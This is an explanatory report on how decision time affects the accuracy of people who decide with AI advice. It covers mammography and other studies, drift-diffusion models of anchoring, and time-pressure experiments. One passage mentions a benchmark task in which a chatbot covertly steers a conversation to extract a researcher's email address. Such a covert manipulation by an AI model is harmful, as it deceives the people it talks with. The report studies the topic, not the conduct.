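# Speed and Accuracy in Human Decisions Made with AI Assistance, Especially on Difficult Cases

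## What speed and accuracy mean when a person decides with AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors, judges, lenders and fraud investigators make some of their decisions this way. A radiologist reading screening mammograms may open an image on which software has marked a suspicious region and scored it from 1 to 100, then decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues timed twelve radiologists as they read 150 such examinations, half of them from women with breast cancer. The readings took an average of 29.4 seconds without the AI and 30.8 seconds with it, a difference that chance could explain. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the AI, on a scale where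 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of cancers from healthy breasts.

Suppose a hospital required another thirty seconds per examination. Each reading would take about twice as long, and 150 examinations would take an extra hour and a quarter. The radiologist might use that time to find a tumour that the software left unmarked. They might also reject a correct mark they would otherwise have accepted, or reach the same answer as before. Whether slowing people down makes them more accurate depends on how often each of these happens, and on which cases.

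### The speed-accuracy tradeoff

The speed-accuracy tradeoff means that, on a given task, a person can answer sooner with more errors or later with fewer. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) dates its first demonstration in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that accuracy varied in an orderly way with the time they took. The tradeoff is usually explained with evidence accumulation models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and more cautious. Researchers commonly fit the relation between time and accuracy with a curve that starts near chance, climbs, and flattens at a ceiling, where more time no longer helps.

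Much of the research on speed and accuracy concerns quick perceptual choices that people make without help. AI advice adds evidence all at once, and that evidence may be better than anything the person could work out alone. Someone who copies a good AI is both fast and accurate, so the usual tradeoff between speed and accuracy does not necessarily apply to decisions made with AI advice.

Decision time here means the time from seeing the case to giving the final answer, including time spent on the AI's advice. The time spent on advice can be substantial. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. When the box was correct, reading took an average of 4.9 seconds longer with it than without it. All three radiologists read with the boxes first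 and without them at least two weeks later, so practice may account for some of the difference.

### Following advice too much, or too little

Overreliance means following the AI when its advice is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that showed overreliance. They gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product, and planted errors among them. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

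In other data, underreliance causes more errors than overreliance. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong, but people adopted its advice only 34% of the time. In 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. People therefore rejected correct advice in about 14% of all cases and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in fewer than 3%.

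The comparison depends on what counts as overreliance. The AI was wrong in 23 of every 100 cases, including about 10 in which the person had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found two definitions in use among 22 experiments. The older one counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, while the newer one counts only cases where the advice changed a correct answer. This report uses the older, broader definition because it requires only the final answer, but that definition does not separate people whom the AI misled from people who would have erred anyway.

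Whether researchers can tell those people apart depends on when the advice appears. In an advice-first design, the AI's answer appears together with the case. In an answer-first design, the person commits to an answer, then sees the advice and may revise. Radiologists call these arrangements "concurrent reader" and "second reader", while Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) call them "AI-before" and "AI-after" in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Only the answer-first design records what the person thought before seeing the advice, which is one reason why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it. Four used the advice-first design, some of them alongside answer-first. Twenty of the 22 experiments also relied on lay participants, so they mostly measured how novices behave.

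Advice first carries a particular risk, anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one sees. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give it a mathematical form. They write the strength of a person's belief in an answer as a product of three factors:

belief in an answer ∝ (fit with the case)^α × (fit with the AI's output)^β × (prior belief)^γ

When all exponents are 1, the person weighs everything as a rational reasoner would. Anchoring corresponds to β above 1, and as β grows without limit, the person comes to agree with the AI every time. In the psychological account behind this, people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, which takes effort, and they stop at the first plausible answer. If so, extra time should let them adjust further, which helps only when the anchor is wrong, since staying close to a correct anchor is best.

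Most such systems are meant to achieve complementarity, where the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, but this is uncommon. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation across 1,955 comparisons. But the combination performed about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone, across the 171 comparisons that allowed this test. Results varied widely between experiments.

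### Difficult for the person, for the AI, or for both

A difficult case is one in which the person, the AI, or both have a high chance of error. Extra time serves a different purpose in each of these situations.

When a case is difficult for the person but not for the AI, the AI is usually right, and accepting its advice is the fastest way to the correct answer. More time can help people who would have rejected the advice at first but accept it after more thought, though it can also lead people who would have accepted it to find reasons to doubt it.

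When a case is difficult only for the AI, the person has something to contribute but may need time to do so. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a task called Hidden Agenda, on which human and AI errors hardly overlapped. The items that people got right and the AI got wrong involved social engineering, such as a chatbot steering a conversation towards extracting a researcher's email address. The case for slowing people down is strongest for items like these. Rastogi and colleagues likewise expect extra time to reduce anchoring on the AI's advice only if the person knows enough to give a different answer.

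When a case is difficult for both the person and the AI, the person has no such knowledge to draw on. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested physicians on complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after finding that its AI model performed poorly on such cases. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment only 47.1% of the time. Another minute with the same chart may change little for a doctor who does not know the answer, but extra time could help if the doctor uses it to get new information, such as a further test or a colleague's opinion.

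How often people and AI find the same cases difficult varies by field. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), panels of three people scored 62.5% on a set of AI-safety questions and an AI model scored 65.3%, but they failed on different items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored more than ten points above either. In mammography, lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI too, which *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls a "partly shared blind spot". *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction when forecasting, and that changing the prompts did not reliably fix this. The overlap is intermediate in the datasets of Berger and colleagues, whose figures imply that people working alone were right on about 73% of the cases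 the AI got right and about 57% of those it got wrong.

Many systems report AI confidence, the AI's estimate of the chance that its advice is correct. Researchers often use this number to sort cases into easy and difficult, but at best it measures how difficult a case is for the AI rather than for the person deciding.

### Imposed time and chosen time

People often confuse how imposed time affects accuracy with how chosen time is related to it. Time is imposed when an experimenter or a system makes people take longer or cuts them short. If the experimenter assigns it at random, a difference in accuracy is an effect of the imposed time. Time is chosen when people decide for themselves how long to take. A difference in accuracy between people who took longer and those who were quicker then reflects the difficulty of the case and the habits of the person, as well as any benefit of thinking.

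The mammography study shows that decision time depends partly on the case. In the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers described how low AI scores seemed to reassure radiologists and let them move quickly through clearly normal images, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look, particularly at subtle cases. In records of such readings, the slow ones would include more of the subtle cases and quite possibly more of the mistakes, but this would not show that looking longer caused the mistakes. Decision time also depends on the person. As *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains, people differ in how much speed they will give up for accuracy, so a slow reader may be cautious or simply less able.

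Heitz uses simulated data to show how differently the two kinds of time can relate to accuracy. He set deadlines of 225, 325 and 425 milliseconds and fixed accuracy at 50%, 70% and 90% respectively, so longer deadlines always meant more accurate answers. Within any one deadline, accuracy could rise, stay flat or fall as response time increased, depending only on whether errors were slightly faster or slower than correct answers. Someone looking at a single deadline could therefore have concluded that slower answers are less accurate, even though allowing more time always improved accuracy.

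Chosen time is still useful, because if unusually slow decisions turn out to be wrong more often, a clinic can send them for a second reading, whatever the reason for the slowness. But chosen time does not show how a compulsory pause would affect decisions. Imposed time is also limited, because a waiting period controls how long the case stays on the screen but not whether the person spends that time thinking.

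### When slowing down pays

A short piece of bookkeeping connects these ideas. Let q be the chance that the AI is right. Let r be the person's accuracy on right-advice cases, where the AI's advice is correct, and w their accuracy on wrong-advice cases, where it is incorrect. Then

accuracy = q·r + (1 − q)·w

This identity is true by definition for any person and any AI. Rastogi and colleagues use a similar one to decide how to allocate limited time. In a yes-or-no task, r is the rate at which people follow right advice and w is the rate at which they reject wrong advice. With more than two options, a high w is harder to achieve, because a doctor can reject a bad treatment and still pick another bad one.

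*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, provides real values for the identity. The AI was right in 73% of cases. Radiologists were right in 78% of the cases where the AI was right and in 28% of the cases where it was wrong. The identity gives an overall accuracy of 0.73 × 0.78 + 0.27 × 0.28, or 64.5%, against the 64% that the study reports. This is lower than the AI's own 73% because the radiologists gained about 7.6 percentage points by catching some of its errors but lost about 16 by overruling it when it was right.

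Any delay affects overall accuracy by changing how often people decide correctly when the advice is right and when it is wrong. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, people working at their normal pace decide correctly in 92% of cases when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. Slowing them down lowers the first figure by 3 points, because they doubt some good advice, and raises the second by 15 points, because they catch more bad advice.

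| Chance that the AI is right (q) | Accuracy at normal pace | Accuracy when slowed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 89.4% | 87.3% | −2.1 |
| 0.833 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 71.2% | 75.4% | +4.2 |

The same delay lowers overall accuracy when the AI is very good and raises it when the AI is mediocre. The break-even value of q is the gain in w divided by the sum of the gain in w and the loss in r, here 15 / (15 + 3), or about 0.83. Above that value, wrong advice is so rare that the delay lowers overall accuracy, even though the gain in w is five times the loss in r. With q at 0.95, the people in the example would do best to copy the AI every time and score 95%.

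The example also assumes that the 3 points and the 15 points stay the same as q changes, which is doubtful. If a hospital delayed only the cases where its AI often fails, q would be low for those cases, and delay would raise overall accuracy under the example's numbers. But if those cases are difficult for the radiologists too, w may rise by 2 points instead of 15, and with the same 3-point loss in r the break-even value of q drops to 0.40. The identity does not determine whether r falls and w rises when people slow down, or by how much. Measuring that requires experiments that impose the decision time and count right-advice and wrong-advice cases separately.

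## What models of decision-making predict for easy and difficult cases

Slowing someone down can raise or lower their accuracy, depending on how good their own evidence is and how strongly the AI's advice influences them. Researchers can calculate both effects with evidence accumulation models. The most widely used is the drift-diffusion model, which grew out of Abraham Wald's statistical work in the 1940s on when to stop collecting data. Psychologists later adopted it to explain how people choose between two options.

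### The drift-diffusion model, step by step

Suppose a doctor has to decide from an X-ray whether a bone is broken. In the model, the doctor keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Each moment of looking adds a small amount in favour of one answer or the other, and the doctor answers once the total reaches a threshold, a, in either direction. To keep the formulas simple, positive numbers stand for the correct answer, whichever it is, so the doctor is right if the total reaches +a first and wrong if it reaches −a first.

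The incoming evidence has an average strength, called the drift and written v, and a random part, called the noise and written s. The drift captures how difficult the case is for the person. A badly displaced fracture gives a skilled doctor a large drift, a hairline crack gives a small one, and an image in which a student can see nothing useful gives a drift of zero. If the evidence misleads, as when a growth line in a child's bone looks like a crack, the drift is negative. Setting the noise to 1 merely fixes the unit of evidence, and then

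accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

where tanh is a curve that climbs from 0 towards 1 as av grows. When v is zero, the mean time is a².

The accuracy formula follows from the distribution of the total, which after time t is a bell curve with mean vt and variance t. Dividing the curve's height at +a by its height at −a gives exp(2av), because t cancels out. By symmetry, the same ratio holds when the total first reaches a threshold. The odds of a correct answer are therefore exp(2av) to 1, however long the answer took.

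The table below shows what happens when the doctor becomes more cautious and doubles the threshold from 1 to 2. All the numbers worked out for this model are illustrations rather than data, and the units of time are arbitrary.

| Case, for the person | Drift v | Accuracy, a = 1 | Accuracy, a = 2 | Mean time, a = 1 | Mean time, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
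| Difficult | 0.5 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 0.92 | 3.05 |
| Hopeless | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Misleading | −0.5 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 0.92 | 3.05 |

On the easy case, accuracy can hardly improve. On the difficult case, accuracy rises by 15 points, but the decision takes more than three times as long. The gain per unit of added time is still about twice as large as on the easy case. On the hopeless case, the doctor spends four times as long and is still guessing. On the misleading case, extra caution lowers accuracy, because a doctor who gathers more bad evidence is wrong more often. Difficulty alone therefore does not determine whether slowing down improves accuracy. Cases with a small positive drift and cases with a small negative drift are both difficult for the person, but extra time raises accuracy on the first kind and lowers it on the second.

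A hospital can control how long a doctor has to decide, but it cannot directly set the doctor's threshold. If the doctor keeps gathering evidence and answers when time is up, accuracy depends on the time allowed. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) derive this case in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*. The answer is right if the total is above zero at the deadline, and the chance of a right answer rises with time whenever the drift is positive. For the difficult case in the table, it is 69% after one unit of time and 84% after four. But a doctor who reaches the threshold early and then waits for the button to unlock will give the same answer as without the wait.

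Time pressure does seem to lower thresholds. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* fitted a related model to people's choices with and without a tight time limit, and found that thresholds were about half a standard deviation lower under the tight limit. Drift rates were also higher, meaning that participants took in evidence faster. Calculations that change only the threshold, like those in the table, leave out the change in drift rate.

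### Why slow answers can be worse even though slowing down helps

Suppose half of a doctor's cases are easy for them (v = 2) and half are difficult (v = 0.5), and the doctor uses the same threshold for both because they cannot tell in advance which is which. If the doctor becomes more cautious by raising the threshold from 1 to 2, their overall accuracy rises from 85.7% to 94.0%.

Difficult cases tend to take longer to answer, so they make up a larger share of the answers as response time increases.

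| Time at which the doctor answers | Share of difficult cases, a = 1 | Accuracy, a = 1 | Accuracy, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 87% | 98% |
| 1 | 66% | 82% | 97% |
| 2 | 93% | 75% | 92% |

Slower answers are less accurate within either accuracy column, even though raising the threshold improves accuracy in every row. Records of the doctor's chosen times would show only the first pattern, with accuracy falling from 87% to 75% as decisions got longer.

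The rows also show that two answers that took equally long can differ in accuracy because the people giving them required different amounts of evidence. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* compared answers with similar response times and found that participants were less accurate under greater time pressure. Lowering the threshold in the drift-diffusion model was enough to reproduce this pattern, although also letting the threshold shrink during the decision made the effect stronger.

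### When people choose their own stopping point

So far the threshold has been a fixed number. A sensible person would choose it by weighing the value of being right against the time spent deciding, and might change it as the decision goes on. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, worked out how someone would do this if every moment of thinking were equally undesirable.

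Their first result is that, when a person decides one fixed case repeatedly, slower answers are more accurate if the threshold rises over time, less accurate if it falls, and equally accurate if it stays constant. A person who has thought for longer has more information, but a person who stopped early usually did so because the early evidence was strong. With a constant threshold, these two effects cancel exactly, which is why t dropped out of the accuracy formula above.

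Whether the threshold should stay constant depends on what the person knows at the start. If they know how far apart the two options are but not which one is better, a constant threshold is best. Evidence that is still balanced after a long time is then due to chance, and the person is in the same position as when they started. If they do not know how far apart the options are, the same balanced evidence suggests that the options are nearly equal, so more thinking has little value and they should pick one. The best threshold in this case eventually shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the time spent.

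The falling threshold greatly reduces accuracy. With parameter values from the 2015 draft's simulations, the threshold is approximately 10/(1 + t), which falls from 2 at time 4 to 1 at time 9. Halving the threshold halves the log odds of being right, so if answers to a particular case at time 4 are right 73% of the time, answers to the same case at time 9 are right only 62% of the time. Yet if an experimenter forced a person to continue from time 4 to time 9, that person would have more information and would do better on average.

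Fudenberg and colleagues prove in their main theorem that people who stop optimally without knowing how hard a case is will, on average across all the cases they meet, be right more often when they are quick. Easy cases produce strong evidence early, so quick answers come disproportionately from easy cases, as in the doctor's records above. This selection, together with the selection within each case, always outweighs the benefit of having gathered more information.

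The theorem requires that people's prior beliefs about their cases are correct. It doesn't strictly cover a radiologist who moves from a screening programme to a cancer referral centre and still expects the old mix of cases, although Fudenberg and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately when beliefs are approximately correct. The theorem also applies to one person at a time. More patient people take longer and are more accurate, so pooling them with less patient colleagues can make slow answers look more accurate than quick ones. Finally, the theorem assumes that the penalty for each extra second of thinking is constant. If that penalty can change arbitrarily during a decision, optimal stopping is compatible with almost any relation between speed and accuracy.

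Laboratory findings partly fit the theory. In experiments that Fudenberg and colleagues cite, slower answers were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when the experimenters rewarded speed. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure may stop more or less at random, so those who happened to stop later would have gathered more evidence. Researchers can also look for the pattern in chess, where a computer can score each move.

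### Very difficult cases can also be quick

The hopeless case took the longest in the first table because the same threshold was used for every case. This changes if people can recognise a hopeless case. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) analyses someone who knows how informative the evidence will be and chooses the threshold accordingly. As cases become more complex, meaning that the drift is smaller relative to the noise, accuracy always falls, while decision time first rises and then falls. Decisions are quick on simple cases because the answer is soon clear, and on very complex ones because further thinking would help too little to justify the time.

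Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and each unit of time subtracts 0.1 points. A person who stops optimally takes an average of 0.52 units on a case with drift 2 and is right 98.6% of the time. With drift 0.5, the average time rises to about 1.14 units and accuracy falls to 75.5%. With drift 0.1, the person gives up after about 0.06 units and is right 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

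A quick answer can therefore mean that the case was easy or that the person gave up because they didn't expect to work it out. The two would be hard to tell apart when AI advice is on the screen, because a person who gives up can copy the advice.

Gonçalves finds a similar ambiguity when comparing people. More able people are always more accurate, but they are faster than others on simple problems and slower on very complex ones, where others give up sooner. If a specialist takes longer than a trainee over a subtle scan, this may be because the specialist can still learn more from it.

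Because decision time is an ambiguous guide to complexity, Gonçalves proposes measuring it by adding a small reward for choosing one of the options. The reward changes more choices in complex problems, where people are less sure of the answer. By the same reasoning, AI advice should influence people most on the cases they find difficult.

Fudenberg et al. and Gonçalves reach different conclusions because they make opposite assumptions about whether people know how difficult a case is. A person using an AI may have partial knowledge of the difficulty. If they treat the AI's displayed confidence as a measure of their own chances of being right, they may stop deliberating too early or too late.

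### Advice as a head start

The simplest way to add AI advice to the drift-diffusion model is to move the starting point. The total begins at x instead of zero, where x is positive if the AI recommends the correct answer and negative if it recommends the wrong one. The chance of a correct answer becomes

accuracy = (1 − exp(−2v(x + a))) / (1 − exp(−4va))

This closely resembles anchoring. Taking logarithms turns the formula of Rastogi and colleagues from a product into a sum, in which the advice contributes the same amount however long the person studies the case. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) makes the same connection and describes effortless AI advice as a corrupted starting point. It proposes adding obstacles to the use of AI and judging them by whether they return the starting point to neutral.

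Giving advice a head start is reasonable if the size of the head start matches how often the advice is right. If a person's own evidence has a strength of 0.5 and always points the right way on average, they are right 73% of the time with a threshold of 1. Advice that is also right 73% of the time therefore justifies a head start of 1, which already reaches the threshold, so the person can answer at once. Advice that is right 62% of the time justifies a head start of 0.5. Anchoring means giving advice a larger head start than its accuracy justifies.

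The table shows what more caution does when the head start is 0.5 towards the AI's answer.

| Person's own evidence | AI's advice | Accuracy, a = 1 | Accuracy, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to the right answer (v = 0.5) | Right | 90% | 94% |
| Points to the right answer (v = 0.5) | Wrong | 46% | 79% |
| None (v = 0) | Right | 75% | 62.5% |
| None (v = 0) | Wrong | 25% | 37.5% |
| Misleads (v = −0.5) | Right | 54% | 21% |
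| Misleads (v = −0.5) | Wrong | 10% | 6% |

A higher threshold makes the head start from the advice matter less and the person's own evidence matter more. When that evidence is good, extra time recovers much of the accuracy lost to wrong advice and slightly raises accuracy when the advice is right. When the evidence is misleading, extra time leads the person to reject correct advice, and accuracy drops from 54% to 21%. When the person has no evidence, extra time only makes them more likely to depart from the advice by chance, which lowers accuracy when the AI is right by as much as it raises accuracy when the AI is wrong. Since most AI systems are right more than half the time, slowing down lowers that person's overall accuracy.

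Suppose that the person's evidence points the right way on 80% of cases and misleads on the other 20%, whatever the AI advises. Doubling the threshold then lowers accuracy from 82.8% to 79.0% when the advice is right and raises it from 38.4% to 64.6% when the advice is wrong. By the bookkeeping identity from the previous section, this raises overall accuracy if the AI is right less than about 87% of the time and lowers it if the AI is right more often. If the person accumulated evidence forever, the advice would stop having any influence and accuracy would settle at 80% on both kinds of case.

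In this model, AI advice can help or harm accuracy more when people find the case difficult. With a threshold of 1 and a drift of 2 (an easy case), accuracy is 86% with wrong advice and 99.8% with right advice, a gap of 13 points. With a drift of 0.5 (a difficult case), the gap is 44 points.

### Advice as a constant push

Advice could also influence people throughout the decision. Someone who has seen the AI's mark on an X-ray may interpret every shadow differently because of it. In the model, this changes the drift instead of the starting point, which leads to a very different prediction about the effect of extra time.

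Suppose a person's own evidence has a drift of 0.5, and advice adds 0.25 when it is right and subtracts 0.25 when it is wrong. With wrong advice, the drift is still positive, at 0.25, and doubling the threshold from 1 to 2, which makes the person take longer to decide, raises accuracy from 62% to 73%. If the advice adds or subtracts 0.75 instead, wrong advice makes the drift −0.25, and doubling the threshold lowers accuracy from 38% to 27%. With right advice, doubling the threshold raises accuracy in both examples, from 82% to 95% when the advice has the weaker effect and from 92% to 99% when it has the stronger one.

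If AI advice mainly gives people a head start toward its answer, its influence fades as they gather evidence, so slowing them down should reduce overreliance whenever their own evidence is sound. If the advice instead pushes them strongly and constantly toward that answer, its influence builds along with the evidence, and slowing them down may only give them time to convince themselves that the AI is right.

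The two accounts also predict different speeds. In the example with a drift of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a head start of 0.5, correct answers take 0.53 units on average with right advice, 0.92 without advice and 1.17 with wrong advice. Right advice should therefore make people much faster, not counting the time spent reading it.

### What fitted models show about people with advice

Researchers can estimate these quantities from the answers people give and the time they take. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues did this with a simulated air-traffic task in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft on crossing paths would come too close. They had up to eight seconds for each. In half the trials, a decision aid that was right 90% of the time displayed its recommendation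 next to the aircraft.

People were correct 94% of the time with right advice and 73% of the time with wrong advice, compared in both cases with 89% on matched trials without advice. Using these figures, the bookkeeping identity gives an overall accuracy of about 92%, slightly better than either the people or the aid alone. Participants had a strong reason to stay alert because the scoring penalised accepting a wrong recommendation nine times as heavily as rejecting a right one.

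The response times do not seem to reflect a head start. Correct answers took 2.08 seconds with right advice and 2.03 seconds without advice, so right advice did not speed people up. Correct answers given against wrong advice took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds on the matched trials.

Strickland and colleagues used a model in which each answer has its own running total of evidence, and the person chooses the answer whose total reaches its threshold first. This model separates two effects of advice that the drift-diffusion model combines because it has only one total. Advice could speed up the evidence for the answer it recommends (excitation) or slow down the evidence for the opposite answer (inhibition). They found a little excitation and a lot of inhibition. Correct advice slowed the evidence for the wrong answer, so people made fewer errors but took about as long as before. When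 the advice was wrong, it slowed the evidence for the right answer, and people who still answered correctly took longer. Thresholds barely changed. The researchers also tested a version of the model in which people process the advice first and start with some evidence already counted towards the answer it recommends, but found no support for it.

Inhibition lasts for the whole decision, so it resembles a constant push more than a head start. But the push was moderate, since people still found the right answer in 73% of wrong-advice trials. This suggests that their own evidence usually outweighed the advice, and the models predict that more time helps when it does. Inhibiting one answer also cannot trigger the other without some evidence from the aircraft themselves, which is a safeguard against wrong advice.

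That safeguard may weaken as AI improves. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of task. People treated the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor, but they added the more reliable aid's recommendations directly to their evidence, and those who trusted the aid more did this more. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general pattern, in which people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are and begin to use excitation when it is more reliable. When a very reliable aid does give wrong advice, it could therefore push people toward the wrong answer so strongly that extra time makes them less accurate. None of these experiments tested this by varying the time limit.

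People may also become more cautious when advice comes from an AI. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed 46 lay participants X-rays of limbs and asked them to agree or disagree with a suggested diagnosis. The researchers attributed the suggestions to an AI in one block and to other participants in another. The suggestions were right about 65% of the time in both blocks. People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's suggestions but agreed with them just as often. The fitted thresholds were higher for AI advice, but evidence accumulated at the same rate.

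In a second experiment, with 46 new participants, the researchers said the human advice came from trained radiologists. The delay for AI advice shrank to 47 milliseconds. When bones were not broken, participants agreed with correct AI advice 88% of the time, compared with 92% for correct advice attributed to radiologists. In the drift-diffusion model, a higher threshold should make people more accurate when their evidence is good. These results show no such benefit, but the difference in thresholds was small, and the researchers had chosen the fractures that were easiest to see.

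Van Maanen and colleagues also report a prior preference for agreeing with advice from any source, which was 5 to 30 times larger than the extra caution about AI. This would be a head start of the kind that Strickland and colleagues did not find, but Van Maanen and colleagues' estimates do not quite fit that description. In their first experiment, when the AI's advice was wrong, agreeing with it required much less evidence than disagreeing (2.84 against 4.57). When the advice was right, agreeing and disagreeing required about the same amount (3.90 against 3.83). A preference that exists before people have looked at the X-ray cannot depend on whether the advice is wrong. Strickland and colleagues kept their thresholds the same for both types of aircraft pair for this reason. Some of the apparent head start may therefore reflect how people processed the images.

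*A race to belief* (2025) studied a different kind of choice and found no head start for either option. It asked people whether they would rely on an AI or a human informant in 30 situations. They leaned towards the AI for factual questions and the human for social ones. In the fitted model, these preferences appeared in the drift, and the starting point was 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. The study measured whom people preferred to ask, but not whether they were right.

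*Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of 28 publications that applied models of this kind to road users, warns that changes in drift, threshold and starting point can offset one another when the models are fitted. A model with a shifted starting point may therefore fit better even if people had no prior preference. Setting different decision times for the same cases would test for such a preference more directly, because the effect of a shifted starting point should fade as people take longer, while the effect of a constant push towards one answer should not.

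## Experiments that set or squeeze the time per decision

The evidence accumulation models predict that extra time helps people reject wrong advice when their own evidence is sound. Rastogi and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2020 by fixing how long each decision lasted. In their experiment, 47 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass a class. Each case showed the AI's prediction beside ten facts about the student, such as past failures, absences and the parents' education. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on until the time ran out.

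Few other experiments have made people with AI advice wait. More often, researchers have hurried some participants and let the rest take their time. These experiments measure how much accuracy people lose when hurried, which may not equal how much they would gain from a compulsory delay.

### Errors that people are able to see

Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment practised on 15 cases with feedback, then judged 36 test cases in four blocks of nine. Each block had a different time per case, in an order randomised for each participant. In every block, the researchers included two wrong predictions, which they made by taking cases the AI had got right with moderate confidence and showing the opposite answer.

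On the planted errors, participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the fitted trend, disagreement rose by about one percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points. On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had.

The planted errors were unusually easy to catch. The AI was a logistic regression, which gives each listed fact a fixed weight and adds them up. When its original prediction was right, the facts on the screen favored the right answer, so the flipped prediction contradicted them. The AI's natural errors arose when the facts favored the wrong answer, for example when a student with few absences and no past failures failed anyway. A person seeing the same ten facts would probably be misled too, and more time would not help. In the drift-diffusion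 model, the person's drift would be positive on the planted errors and often negative on the natural ones.

The AI predictions shown to participants were right in 21 of 36 cases (58.3%). Eight of the 15 errors were planted, which leaves seven natural errors among the 28 unaltered cases, or 25%. Participants disagreed with the AI on only about 10% of the unaltered cases, so even if every disagreement was justified, they caught only about 40% of the natural errors. Giving them 15 more seconds did not make them disagree more often on these cases. On the eight cases with planted errors, the extra time raised accuracy by 19 points, which added about four points to overall accuracy. Without the planted errors, it would probably have added very little.

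The researchers also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases but much too high for the test cases. They did this to induce anchoring, so people who knew the real figure might have needed less time to start disagreeing with the AI. Participants also spent some of the imposed time just waiting. Only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all of it, while 24 said they did so occasionally and eight rarely or never.

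### A clock that people could overrun

Swaroop and colleagues used a clock to hurry participants, who played doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the participant chose one medicine. The best medicine earned 1 point, an acceptable but inferior one earned 0.5, and a wrong one earned nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so someone who always followed it would average 0.70 points per puzzle. The AI also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules.

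In the time-pressure condition, a clock counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle and turned red at zero. In the answer-first design, participants had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider after seeing the advice. The clock created urgency, but participants could still answer after it ran out.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with time pressure in every other shift. Under time pressure, overreliance in the advice-first design rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, a difference that chance could explain. People seem to have kept the habits they learned under pressure after it was removed. Those who started without pressure behaved differently in their second unpressured shift than in their first, keeping up the faster pace of the pressured shift in between. Comparing the same person's pressured and unpressured shifts therefore understates the effect of pressure.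 Removing time pressure also may not slow people down, at least for a while.

In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people each work a single 20-minute session, with or without the clock. In the table, overreliance is the rate at which participants gave the AI's answer on puzzles where its advice was inferior or wrong.

| Condition | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds, no clock | Seconds, clock | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock |
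|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

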